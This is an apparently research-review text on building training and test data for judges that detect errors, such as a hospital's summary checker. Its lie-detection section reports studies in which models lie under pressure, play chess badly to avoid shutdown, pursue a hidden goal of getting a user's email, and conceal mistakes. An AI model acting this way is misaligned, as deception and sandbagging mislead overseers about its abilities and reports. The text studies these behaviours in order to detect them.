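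Finally, the researchers scanned current public projects and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. They considered a warning worth acting on if it identified a bug or a minor quality problem, such as an unused variable. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 60 were worth acting on, close to the precision in the test. Of the wrong-operator warnings, 86 were worth acting on, but 80 of those were quality problems, mostly unconventional ways of comparing values. Only 20 of the swapped-argument warnings were worth acting on, far below the test precision of 74%. Most of the false alarms about swapped arguments involved functions specific to one project, which the detector had never seen.

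### Bugs that models introduce by accident

Real bugs are scarce, so a developer might instead collect mistakes that a model makes while attempting another task. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared these accidental bugs with deliberate ones. The study used the bugs to train agents that repair software, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

The researchers created bugs with a method called FeatAdd, in which they told Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to an existing program without breaking anything else. If a test that used to pass then failed, they counted the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same model to insert subtle bugs on purpose, a method they call BugInstruct. They also used two existing collections of bugs: SWE-smith, made with rules and model rewrites, and R2E-Gym, made by reversing past changes by human programmers.

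A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. Most BugInstruct bugs involved either errors in tracking a program's state or unintended sharing of data, as in the list example from CriticGPT. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the types, closer to the distribution in human-written changes. But the BugInstruct prompt had suggested shared data and hidden state, so the narrow range may be due more to the instructions than to the bugs being deliberate. Doctors who are given a list of example errors may likewise produce mostly errors of the kinds listed.

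The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs from the two existing collections, followed by about 1,200 more from one of four sources. The last column shows the share of 500 real repair tasks that the model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the extra bugs | Bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired (%) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
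| No extra bugs | – | 49.9 |
| Human changes reversed (R2E-Gym) | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| Rules and rewrites (SWE-smith) | 65.9 | 50.5 |
| Deliberate bugs (BugInstruct) | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Accidental bugs (FeatAdd) | 41.4 | 51.9 |

Training on accidental bugs gave the best score, but it beat training on deliberate bugs by only about ten tasks out of 500. The same extra training did not improve a 14-billion-parameter model. The accidental bugs were also the hardest to repair, so their difficulty might explain the result just as well as their realism.

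The accidental bugs were less realistic in size than the deliberate ones. They came from changes averaging 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, while deliberate bugs averaged 435 tokens and 1.3 files. The real repair tasks averaged 394 tokens and 1.2 files. The prompt for the accidental bugs had asked for a complex change to at least two files.

Some of the accidental bugs were arguably not bugs, and an agent trained on these cases learns to undo harmless improvements. In one case, the model added a new category of data to a library, and a test failed because it checked for the old list of categories. In another, the model improved the contrast of a colour scheme, and the failing test printed a message with congratulations and a request to update the stored values.

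The hospital could adapt the idea by asking its policy for summaries that are harder to write, such as ones half the usual length, and collecting the mistakes. These would be the policy's own errors, although the unusual request might change which errors it makes. Doctors would still have to find them, because summaries don't come with tests that would reveal them.

### Factual errors in news summaries

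Research on news summaries is closer to the hospital's problem. Kryściński and colleagues studied the mistakes of summarisation models and wrote rules to imitate the common ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing a "not". They applied these rules to sentences from news articles to produce about a million examples, half of them incorrect. They then used the examples to train FactCC, a version of BERT that judges whether an article supports a sentence.

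On 503 sentences written by summarisation models, FactCC had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect sentences) of 74.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The same model scored about 52% when trained on general collections for checking facts or logical implication. Training on rule-made errors in the right kind of text therefore worked much better than training on unrelated data. FactCC's remaining mistakes mostly involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to notice but hard to produce by rule.

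Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested whether such training errors matched those of real summarisers. They compared FactCC's rules with a method that takes the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model and assumes it contains an error. The summaries came from CNN/Daily Mail, where they stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, where each one compresses a BBC article into a single heavily reworded sentence. The table gives the range of balanced accuracies for three detector designs.

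| Training errors | Collection | New errors of the same kind (%) | Summarisers' own errors (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Made by rule | CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 |
| Poor paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 |
| Made by rule | XSum | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Poor paraphrases | XSum | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |

On XSum, detectors that were nearly perfect on inserted errors did little better than guessing on real ones. The paraphrases did no better than the rules overall, even though a model had written them without being told to make errors. Accidental errors are therefore not necessarily realistic if they come from a different model doing a different task.

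The two researchers sorted errors by hand to find how the inserted ones differed from real ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, summarisers mostly garbled events when they shortened or merged sentences. One wrote that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced errors about events almost entirely by swapping pronouns. On XSum, 60% of the errors introduced information absent from the article. Swapping names within an article cannot imitate these errors.

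Real errors were a better source of training data, but only for similar summaries. The best detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 78.7% on XSum and 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail. The 78.7% also depended on labels that marked the incorrect words. With a single label for each summary, the simplest detector scored 65.6%. Within XSum, detectors did about equally well on a summariser's errors whether or not the training data included that summariser's outputs. A hospital that updates its policy model may be able to keep using old errors if the task and training data stay much the same, but it should check again if it changes the style of its summaries.

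Developers also need real errors to decide when to stop training. As Goyal and Durrett trained their detectors on inserted errors, accuracy on similar inserted errors rose steadily, while accuracy on real errors fluctuated widely. A developer who tests only on inserted errors could easily keep a version that performs poorly on real ones.

A later paper, *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022), used a trained text generator instead of fixed rules to insert several kinds of plausible error into human-written summaries. Adding the altered summaries to a general dataset on logical implication improved the detection of factual errors on four benchmarks. This result supports using more varied edits, but it doesn't show that the inserted errors occur in the same proportions as real ones.

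### Measuring the distance between two sets of errors

The total variation distance gives a single measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of examples *A*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, uses it to limit how much an audit on a fixed preference dataset can misstate a model's risk in use. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, the average losses on the two distributions satisfy

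$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The paper prints a looser version with an extra factor of 2, which is necessary only if losses can also be negative.

In the hospital example, let *P* be natural errors and *Q* inserted ones, and let the loss be 1 when the judge passes a faulty summary and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the false negative rate. The summaries that the judge passes form one possible set *A*, so the two false negative rates cannot differ by more than the distance between *P* and *Q*. If the judge misses 8% of inserted errors and the distance is exactly 0.30, it misses at most 38% of natural ones.

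Nobody can compute the distance directly for text, but a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, can show that it is at least a certain size. Suppose a test contains equal numbers from each set, and let *A* be the examples that the discriminator labels "inserted". Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 Q(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)\le \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

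Rearranging gives TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 65% implies a distance of at least 0.30. For example, the discriminator might label 70 of 100 inserted errors and 40 of 100 natural errors as "inserted". It is right on 130 of the 200 examples, and the two rates differ by 0.30. With 200 test examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 58%, which would imply a distance of at least 0.16.

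Substituting this minimum into the earlier bound does not guarantee the judge's performance, because the true distance may be much larger than 0.30. A better discriminator might detect differences that this one did not. Even an accuracy of 50% shows only that this discriminator found no difference. But a large distance may be harmless if it comes from something irrelevant, such as the format of dates.

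Inserted errors can also lack a serious type of natural error even when the distance is small. If 2% of natural errors are wrong doses and no inserted errors are, the distance could be as low as 0.02, yet the judge could miss every wrong dose.

### CriticGPT's discriminators

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to check the bugs that contractors had inserted for CriticGPT. Each discriminator estimated the probability that a piece of code was good. Its training data included altered code and a large amount of other good and bad code. On a balanced test of whether someone had tampered with the code, small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

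The small models' difficulty suggests that the bugs had no obvious marks, such as a characteristic layout. By the formula above, their accuracy shows only a small minimum distance between altered and unaltered code. The larger models' higher accuracy shows a larger minimum distance, but not necessarily more marks of editing, because these models may have been better at finding the bugs themselves.

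In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This is another reason a discriminator's failure to tell two sets apart doesn't prove they are alike.

### Comparing edited answers with naturally faulty ones

To check whether inserted errors are realistic, the developer needs to compare the edited answers with answers that contain natural errors. Comparing them only with their correct originals isn't enough, because an answer with an inserted error should differ from its original whether or not the error is realistic. Answers with harmless edits provide a third comparison, which can isolate the traces left by editing itself.

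| Sets to tell apart | What the discriminator could be using |
|---|---|
| Sound originals and harmlessly edited copies | Marks of editing |
| Sound originals and copies with an inserted error | Marks of editing, or the error |
| Natural errors and inserted errors | Marks of editing, or differences between the errors |

Suppose the hospital's discriminator scores 50% on the first comparison and 70% on the third. If harmful edits leave the same traces as harmless ones, the errors themselves probably differ. Both sets should cover similar trials, or the discriminator may tell them apart by subject.

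The hospital can then sort the errors by type, as Goyal and Durrett did. Perhaps 70% of inserted errors are wrong figures, 20% are omissions and 10% are overstated conclusions, compared with 30%, 45% and 25% of natural errors. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.40, which is also a lower bound on the total variation distance. Unlike a discriminator's score, these counts show what to change. In this case, the hospital's editors should swap fewer figures and delete more mentions of side effects.

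The main obstacle is collecting enough natural errors. If one summary in 200 is faulty, doctors must read about 20,000 to find 100. They will also overlook some of the subtle errors, so the sample, like CriticGPT's natural bugs, will contain too few of the errors that the judge most needs to catch. Matching the edits to such a sample exactly would remove some of the hard errors that made editing worthwhile. The hospital should correct obvious mismatches, such as a missing type of error, but keep subtle edits even when few recorded natural errors resemble them.

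## Deciding how much wider data to mix in

A hospital that has real summaries and small, realistic edits of them still has to decide what else to put in its training data. Adding wider data may help, because three studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that data closer to the policy's own errors is always better. Two of the studies trained lie detectors, and the third trained a model to confess its mistakes.

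### On-policy lies and unfamiliar lies

A lie detector is trained to judge whether a model has stated something it knows to be false. Earlier detectors did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie, possibly because developers had trained them on off-policy examples. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this by getting open models to lie and using the results as training data. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

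They first asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure, for example by telling it to protect a company's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 checked the second against the known facts and decided whether it was a lie. This check changed about 25% of the original labels. The 12 settings included denying known facts, playing chess badly to avoid being shut down, agreeing with a user's mistake, and giving a false reason for an answer.

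The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" They trained on half the lie types and tested on both halves. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{lie}) > s(\text{truth})\big)$$

Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truthful answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a lie and a truthful answer, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

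Fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types included in training. On other types, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining datasets closed the gap.

Detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

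- The model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star beside an option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a different reason. It may have had no access to the real one.
- Some labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question, without any intention to mislead.
- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may hold different beliefs while in that role, which would make the label "lie" wrong.

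In each case, a detector could score well on familiar types by learning their surface form. Under the last two explanations, the labels are as much at fault as the choice of data.

The study shows that on-policy examples of some errors may teach a judge little about others. It did not include a matched set of off-policy lies, so it does not show whether those would have worked better. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 from prompting alone, so a developer should try a stronger prompted judge before paying for a training set.

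### Confessing foreign errors

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li made a closer comparison by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on two versions of a set of short dialogues. In each dialogue, the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reports whether the answer was right. In one version, the wrong answers were ones GPT-4.1 had given when asked the same question ten times. In the other, they were "foreign" answers, options it had never chosen. The questions, format and wording were otherwise the same.

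Training a model to confess foreign errors transferred further than training it to confess its own. In one test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to defend it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. The model trained on foreign errors confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. The model trained on its own errors showed a difference of only 5 points, the same as before training. The gap between the models was larger when they acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. Only the model trained on foreign errors reliably revealed the goal under open-ended questioning.

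But that model also became much less accurate. It was wrong 48% of the time on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors and 9% for the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the wrong answers in the dialogues, which the model learned to give as well as to confess.

Neither of two explanations for the better transfer held up when tested. The first was that the model failed to learn from its own errors because it classified them as correct. If so, training on errors it rarely made should have worked better than training on errors it made often, but the results were nearly identical. The second was that the model had merely learned to reject its own answers, but both trained models also rejected 89% of wrong answers from other sources.

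All of this evidence comes from one model, mostly from single training runs. The method also trained a model to report on itself, and it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to a separate judge. The hospital's judge does not write the summaries, so false figures in its training data would not make the policy less accurate.

### Matching the detector to its use

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR AI, compared on-policy and off-policy data for a separate detector. The detector is a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations. It flags suspicious answers for an expensive, reliable labeller, and a cheap labeller handles the rest. The resulting preferences are used to train a reward model.

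The off-policy answers came from people or leading commercial models. To get the on-policy answers, the researchers prompted the model itself to write a truthful and a deceptive answer, then kept the pairs that another model verified. Because of this prompting and selection, these answers were not strictly on-policy. The table compares false positive rates, the share of truthful answers flagged as lies, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

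| Detector trained on | Detector used on | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Off-policy | Lowest at both sizes |
| Off-policy | On-policy | Highest; more than half of truthful answers at 8 billion when the detector had to catch nearly all lies |
| On-policy | Off-policy | Much worse at 70 billion, almost as high as the row above |
| On-policy | On-policy | Low at 70 billion, as long as the detector had to catch no more than 90% of lies |

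The best result involved no on-policy data, probably because the off-policy answers were shorter and contained fewer distractions. A mismatch between training and use made the detector worse. A judge of a policy's outputs will be applied to on-policy data, which is a good argument for including plenty of it in training.

Training a detector on different subject matter also raised false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the task's own data flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, a detector trained on one of those two datasets flagged more than 30%. At the larger Llama size, the source of the data made little clear difference to the final policy's honesty, so the main drawback was unnecessary review.

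Off-policy training can transfer well. An abstract from the Actionable Interpretability workshop describes similar activation classifiers that were trained on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes ones. They averaged above 0.91 AUROC on varied real data. Besides the training data, a developer can change which parts of the activations a detector uses. The detectors in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used only a few of the main directions of variation in a model's activations, and on three unfamiliar datasets they nearly matched detectors trained on the test data's own distribution.

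Results for training policies, rather than judges, are also mixed. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from a stronger model's answers, while models that already followed instructions well learned more from their own answers.

### Counterfactually augmented data and its critics

Researchers had a similar argument about small edits several years earlier. The film-review study by Kaushik and colleagues, which introduced counterfactually augmented data, suggested that such edits could help classifiers on other kinds of text. BERT trained on 1,700 original and 1,700 edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals. The version trained with edited reviews also did better on Twitter posts and restaurant reviews.

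A small share of edits, such as 8% of the training data, could be enough. When the researchers added the 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2% and its accuracy on edited ones rose from 88.3% to 93.9%.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such advantage on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on either 1,700 seeds plus 6,600 edits or 8,300 ordinary examples. The two resulting models did about equally well on text from other sources. Adding the edits helped compared with using the seeds alone, but it made the model worse at handling misleading negation. The edited dataset contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the ordinary one, because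 each edit repeats most of its seed.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can make a model ignore relevant evidence. For example, if a picture caption describes two children eating pizza, the claim "The two children are eating something" is true. An editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so a simple model learns to give it no weight and may also accept "three children". In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that editing only some relevant features can be worse than not editing at all. This happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal.

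They then trained RoBERTa on one edit family at a time and tested it on several. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half seeds and half edits, except for the ordinary set in the first row. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
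| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase changes | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on phrase changes, the broadest family, hurt accuracy on other families the least.

As Joshi and He added edit families, accuracy on text from other sources rose, even though the training set stayed at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits of the existing kinds helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also found that more varied synthetic data brought a detector closer to one trained on real data. But variety does not always help, and the lie detectors gained nothing from combined datasets. Howard and colleagues favoured looser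 edits but still found it important that many examples stay fairly similar to their originals.

### The price of an edit

Comparisons at equal size ignore the fact that an edit may be cheaper than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, worked out when this makes edits worthwhile. If a new example costs 1 and an edit costs *r*, a group of one seed and *c* − 1 edits costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, so a budget *b* buys

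$$C = \frac{b}{1+(c-1)r}$$

groups. They paid $0.20 per edited yes-or-no question and estimated $0.60 for a new one, so *r* was about a third. With groups of four, a budget for 1,500 new questions would then buy 750 groups, or 3,000 questions in all.

When an edit cost as much as a new example, the edits gave no clear advantage on two of the three tests. When an edit cost 60% as much or less, the edits improved accuracy on both expert-edited questions and another dataset. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that edits can take as long to write as new examples, in which case a developer may gain little from them.

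The hospital should work out the ratio separately for sound and faulty summaries. Real sound summaries are plentiful, but if one summary in 200 is faulty, doctors must read about 200 to find a natural error. If an edit takes as much work as reading five summaries, that is 2.5% of the work of finding a natural error.

### Adversarial and ordinary questions

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, compared attacks with ordinary examples. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling a model or with no model involved. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

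The table shows RoBERTa's results after training on questions from workers who were trying to fool BERT, or on the same number of ordinary questions. "All attempts" is a random sample of those workers' questions, whether or not they fooled BERT. The original data are 23,100 existing questions, and each new set has about 11,300. The figures are simple averages of the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

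| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original data | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Successful attacks | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| All attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| New ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data plus successful attacks | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data plus all attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data plus new ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Adding successful attacks to the original data raised the score on adversarial tests by 10 points but lowered it on the other datasets by more than 4. Adding a sample of all attempts raised the adversarial score by the same amount without lowering the others. A developer who keeps only the edits that the judge gets wrong may therefore be discarding useful examples. Wrong labels might partly explain the difference, because a mislabelled question can easily look like a successful attack, and the researchers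 had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

Workers who tried to fool the model wrote a different mix of questions. In the held-out development data, 50 successful attacks began with "when", compared with 148 ordinary questions, perhaps because BERT was good at dates. The researchers suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix closer to the original.

Attacks may become more varied if the model keeps changing. Over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, workers attacking a regularly updated model wrote statements with more varied vocabulary and grammar than workers with no model to fool.

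### How much coverage a small share buys

A simple calculation gives the least that a developer can conclude about each kind of example from a judge's overall error. Divide the data into families, where family *k* has share *w*ₖ and the judge is wrong on a fraction *e*ₖ of it. The overall error is

$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so *w*ₖ*e*ₖ is at most *E*, and therefore

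$$e_k \le \frac{E}{w_k}$$

The limit is useful only when a family's share of the data is larger than the overall error. Suppose the overall error is 1%. If omitted side effects make up a tenth of the data, the judge is wrong on at most 10% of them. If they make up a thousandth, the formula gives a limit of 1,000%, which rules nothing out. A set of 10,000 examples would then include ten with omitted side effects, and the judge could get all ten wrong while adding only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error.

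The same formula applies to the real data. If unedited summaries make up 60% of the mix, a 1% overall error means the error on them is at most 1.7%. Using wider data for the other 40% therefore raises the worst-case error on unedited summaries by only 0.7 points, provided that the overall error stays the same. But wider data are often harder, and if the overall error rises to 3%, the worst-case error on unedited summaries rises to 5%.

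Adding easy examples does not lower the limit on a difficult family's error. Suppose the judge has a 5% error on 1,000 examples in a difficult family, and a developer adds 4,000 invented examples that it always gets right. The overall error falls to 1%, but the difficult family is now only a fifth of the data, so the limit on its error is 1% divided by one fifth, which is still 5%. This matters in practice because *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that its image classifiers recognised synthetic examples more reliably than matching real ones.

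The limit applies only to the examples used to measure the error. Like the total variation bound, it does not cover natural omissions that differ from the edited ones, and low error on training data does not guarantee low error on new data. It also describes the worst case, where all of a judge's errors are in one family, which is rare. Measuring each family separately gives a better estimate when there are enough examples.

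### Setting and revising the mix

The hospital can use these results to choose a starting mix and improve it, though they do not identify one correct proportion. Suppose the hospital has room for 10,000 training examples and expects an overall error of about 1%.

| Part of the mix | Share | Highest possible error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unedited real summaries | 60% | 1.7% |
| Real summaries with harmless edits | 10% | 10% |
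| Wrong figures | 10% | 10% |
| Omitted side effects | 10% | 10% |
| Overstated conclusions | 5% | 20% |
| Invented summaries with other serious faults | 5% | 20% |

It can then proceed as follows:

1. **List the families.** Include errors that doctors have found and dangerous ones they have not yet seen, such as a wrong dose. For each family, decide the highest acceptable error and divide the expected overall error by it to get a minimum share. If the shares add up to more than the whole mix, the hospital needs a more accurate judge or separate measurements for each family.
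2. **Keep at least half the weight on real data.** This is a cautious default, not a proven optimum. If real examples are scarce, the hospital can weight the loss instead of discarding wider data:

   $$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wider}}$$

*Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) uses α = 0.5 with ten synthetic images for each real one. Without the weighting, real images would contribute an eleventh of the loss. With weighting, the shares in the coverage calculation should be shares of the total weight.
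3. **The rest should cover many families.** Adding a new family should come before adding more examples to one that is already well represented. Each family should include some edits that the judge already handles.
4. **A trial run should leave out some families.** If the judge does well on omissions without having trained on any, they may need only a small share. If it does badly, as the lie detectors did on unfamiliar lies, the hospital should expect similar trouble with errors nobody has listed.
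5. **The hospital should compare several mixes of the same size.** It could try 10%, 40% and 70% wider data, with a few training runs for each. One further version should replace the edits with ordinary labelled summaries, to check that the edits are worth making.
6. **The rule for choosing a mix should be set in advance.** For example, among the mixes that keep false alarms on real summaries below 2%, the hospital could take the one with the lowest error on its worst family.

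The hospital must also reset the judge's threshold on real data. About 30% of the examples in this mix are faulty, compared with 0.5% of summaries in use, so the odds of a fault are about 85 times lower in use. If the judge's probabilities are accurate for the training mix, a predicted probability of 90% therefore corresponds to roughly 10% in use. The hospital could also adapt the judge by training it on the wide mix first and finishing on real data, as in two-stage training for bug detectors, but it would need enough real errors for the second stage.

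The hospital will need to revise the mix as new errors appear. If doctors find the judge passing a new kind of fault, the hospital should add a family for it, even with only a few real examples to imitate. If false alarms rise, it should add real fault-free summaries and harmless edits that resemble the ones the judge wrongly flagged. When the policy changes, the hospital should first replace old seeds with new outputs, because a mismatch between the seeds and the policy's outputs did the most damage in FAR AI's experiment.

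A reward model needs a larger share of wider data than a filter does, and it needs to be revised more often. After each stage of training a policy against it, developers can sample the policy's highest-scoring answers, label them, and give more weight to any faults they find.

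## Testing whether the judge has become more reliable

Suppose the hospital retrains its judge on edited summaries, and the new version catches more faults in a test than the old one. The judge may have become more reliable, or it may have learned the editors' habits or started to flag more summaries of every kind. One overall score isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Four test sets

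| Test set | Contents | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary real data | A random sample of the policy's current summaries | False alarms |
| Natural errors | Faulty summaries that the policy wrote by itself | False negative rate |
| Known families | New edits of kinds used in training, such as wrong figures | False negative rate for each family |
| Withheld families | Edits of kinds kept out of training, such as wrong doses | False negative rate for each family |

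Both edited sets should also include harmless edits, to expose an oversensitive judge. The consistency measure used for contrast sets suits both of them.

Doctors should collect the natural errors without seeing any judge's verdicts. If the hospital used only errors that the old judge had flagged, the old judge would score 100% and no replacement could look better. Almost any replacement would look better if the hospital used only errors that the old judge had missed.

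The hospital should choose the withheld families before training and, if possible, have different people write them. Once developers have studied the judge's failures on a withheld family and added training examples to fix them, that family is no longer withheld, and they need a new one.

The table shows how to read changes from the old judge to the new one.

| Known families | Withheld families | Natural errors | False alarms | Likely meaning |
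|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Same | Same | The judge has learned these edits or their style, and is no more reliable in use |
| Better | Same | Better | Same | It catches more real errors of the trained kinds, but unfamiliar kinds still get through |
| Better | Better | Same | Same | It may be detecting traces of editing, or the inserted errors may be unrealistic |
| Better | Better | Better | Worse | It may only have become more suspicious |
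| Better | Better | Better | Same | It has probably improved |

A result of "same" may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. If the judge misses 30 of 100 natural errors, its true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

To check whether a judge has only become more suspicious, the hospital can set both judges' thresholds so that each flags, say, 2% of error-free real summaries, and then compare the errors they miss. It should also work out how much extra work false alarms would create for doctors. About 50 in every 10,000 summaries are faulty. Cutting the false negative rate from 20% to 10% would catch five more of them, while raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 3% would send doctors about 100 more error-free summaries.

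Ziegler and colleagues reported how often each of their story classifiers flagged harmless snippets. The rate was 25.5% for the original classifier and 24.5% for the final one, each with a margin of about 0.3 points. The final classifier was harder to attack, and it did not flag harmless snippets more often.

### Keeping a seed's edits together

All edits of one seed must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Suppose the training data include the real summary with a stroke rate of 4.5%, labelled sound, and a copy with 5.4%, labelled faulty. If the test data include a copy with 3.5%, the judge can reject it by recalling the correct figure from training, without checking the trial report. That would not help it judge summaries of a new trial. Several summaries of the same trial cause the same problem, so the hospital should split its data by trial report.

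Rewrites of validation examples can easily leak into training data. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' rewriting tool put 15 rewrites of validation snippets into their training data, and the team found this only after training the final classifiers. Correcting the error didn't change which settings they would have chosen, and the bug didn't affect their separate test set.

Shared sources can have a similar effect across public datasets. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on a judge trained on a public dataset to evaluate answers about images. On a benchmark that shared source images with its training data, the judge led only at the largest model size. On another benchmark, it trailed at every size.

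Edits of one seed also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated examples, because the judge tends to get them right or wrong together. With *m* edits per seed and a correlation ρ between their results, *n* edits are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the hospital tests on 1,000 edits of 200 seeds and ρ is 0.5, it has the equivalent of about 333 examples. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent would be too narrow.

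### How little random testing shows about rare failures

On Ziegler and colleagues' ordinary test set, three of the four classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets and the other missed 3. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30% with 2 misses and 0.03% to 0.36% with 3, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. Even a classifier that missed nothing could not have been reliably distinguished from the original, because a difference of two misses can easily arise by chance.

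The usual formula for the number of injurious snippets needed per classifier is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false negative rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *p*₁ = 2/2,447 and *p*₂ = 3/2,447, *n* is about 96,000. At that size, one classifier would miss about 78 snippets and the other about 118. Since 2.4% of ordinary snippets describe an injury, labellers would have to read about 4 million snippets for each classifier.

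This calculation assumes that the true rates equal the observed ones, that each classifier gets its own random sample of independent snippets, and that every label is correct. Testing both classifiers on the same snippets can require far fewer of them, because only the snippets they disagree on affect the comparison. The classifier with three misses, which had trained on hand-written attacks, missed the same two snippets as the original plus one more. If it always missed every snippet the original missed, plus some others, about 19,000 injurious snippets would be enough, or 800,000 ordinary ones. If the two classifiers never missed the same snippet, the test would again need 96,000 injurious snippets. The lower estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single snippet.

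That snippet's label is also debatable. It is about a character with a cut arm, and the final sentence says only that someone will have to stay for a couple of nights. The researchers thought this arguably meant the injury was worse than expected, but saw other plausible readings. Labellers disagreed about 391 of the 100,033 snippets in the test, more than a hundred times the number of misses, so a few changed labels could reverse the ranking.

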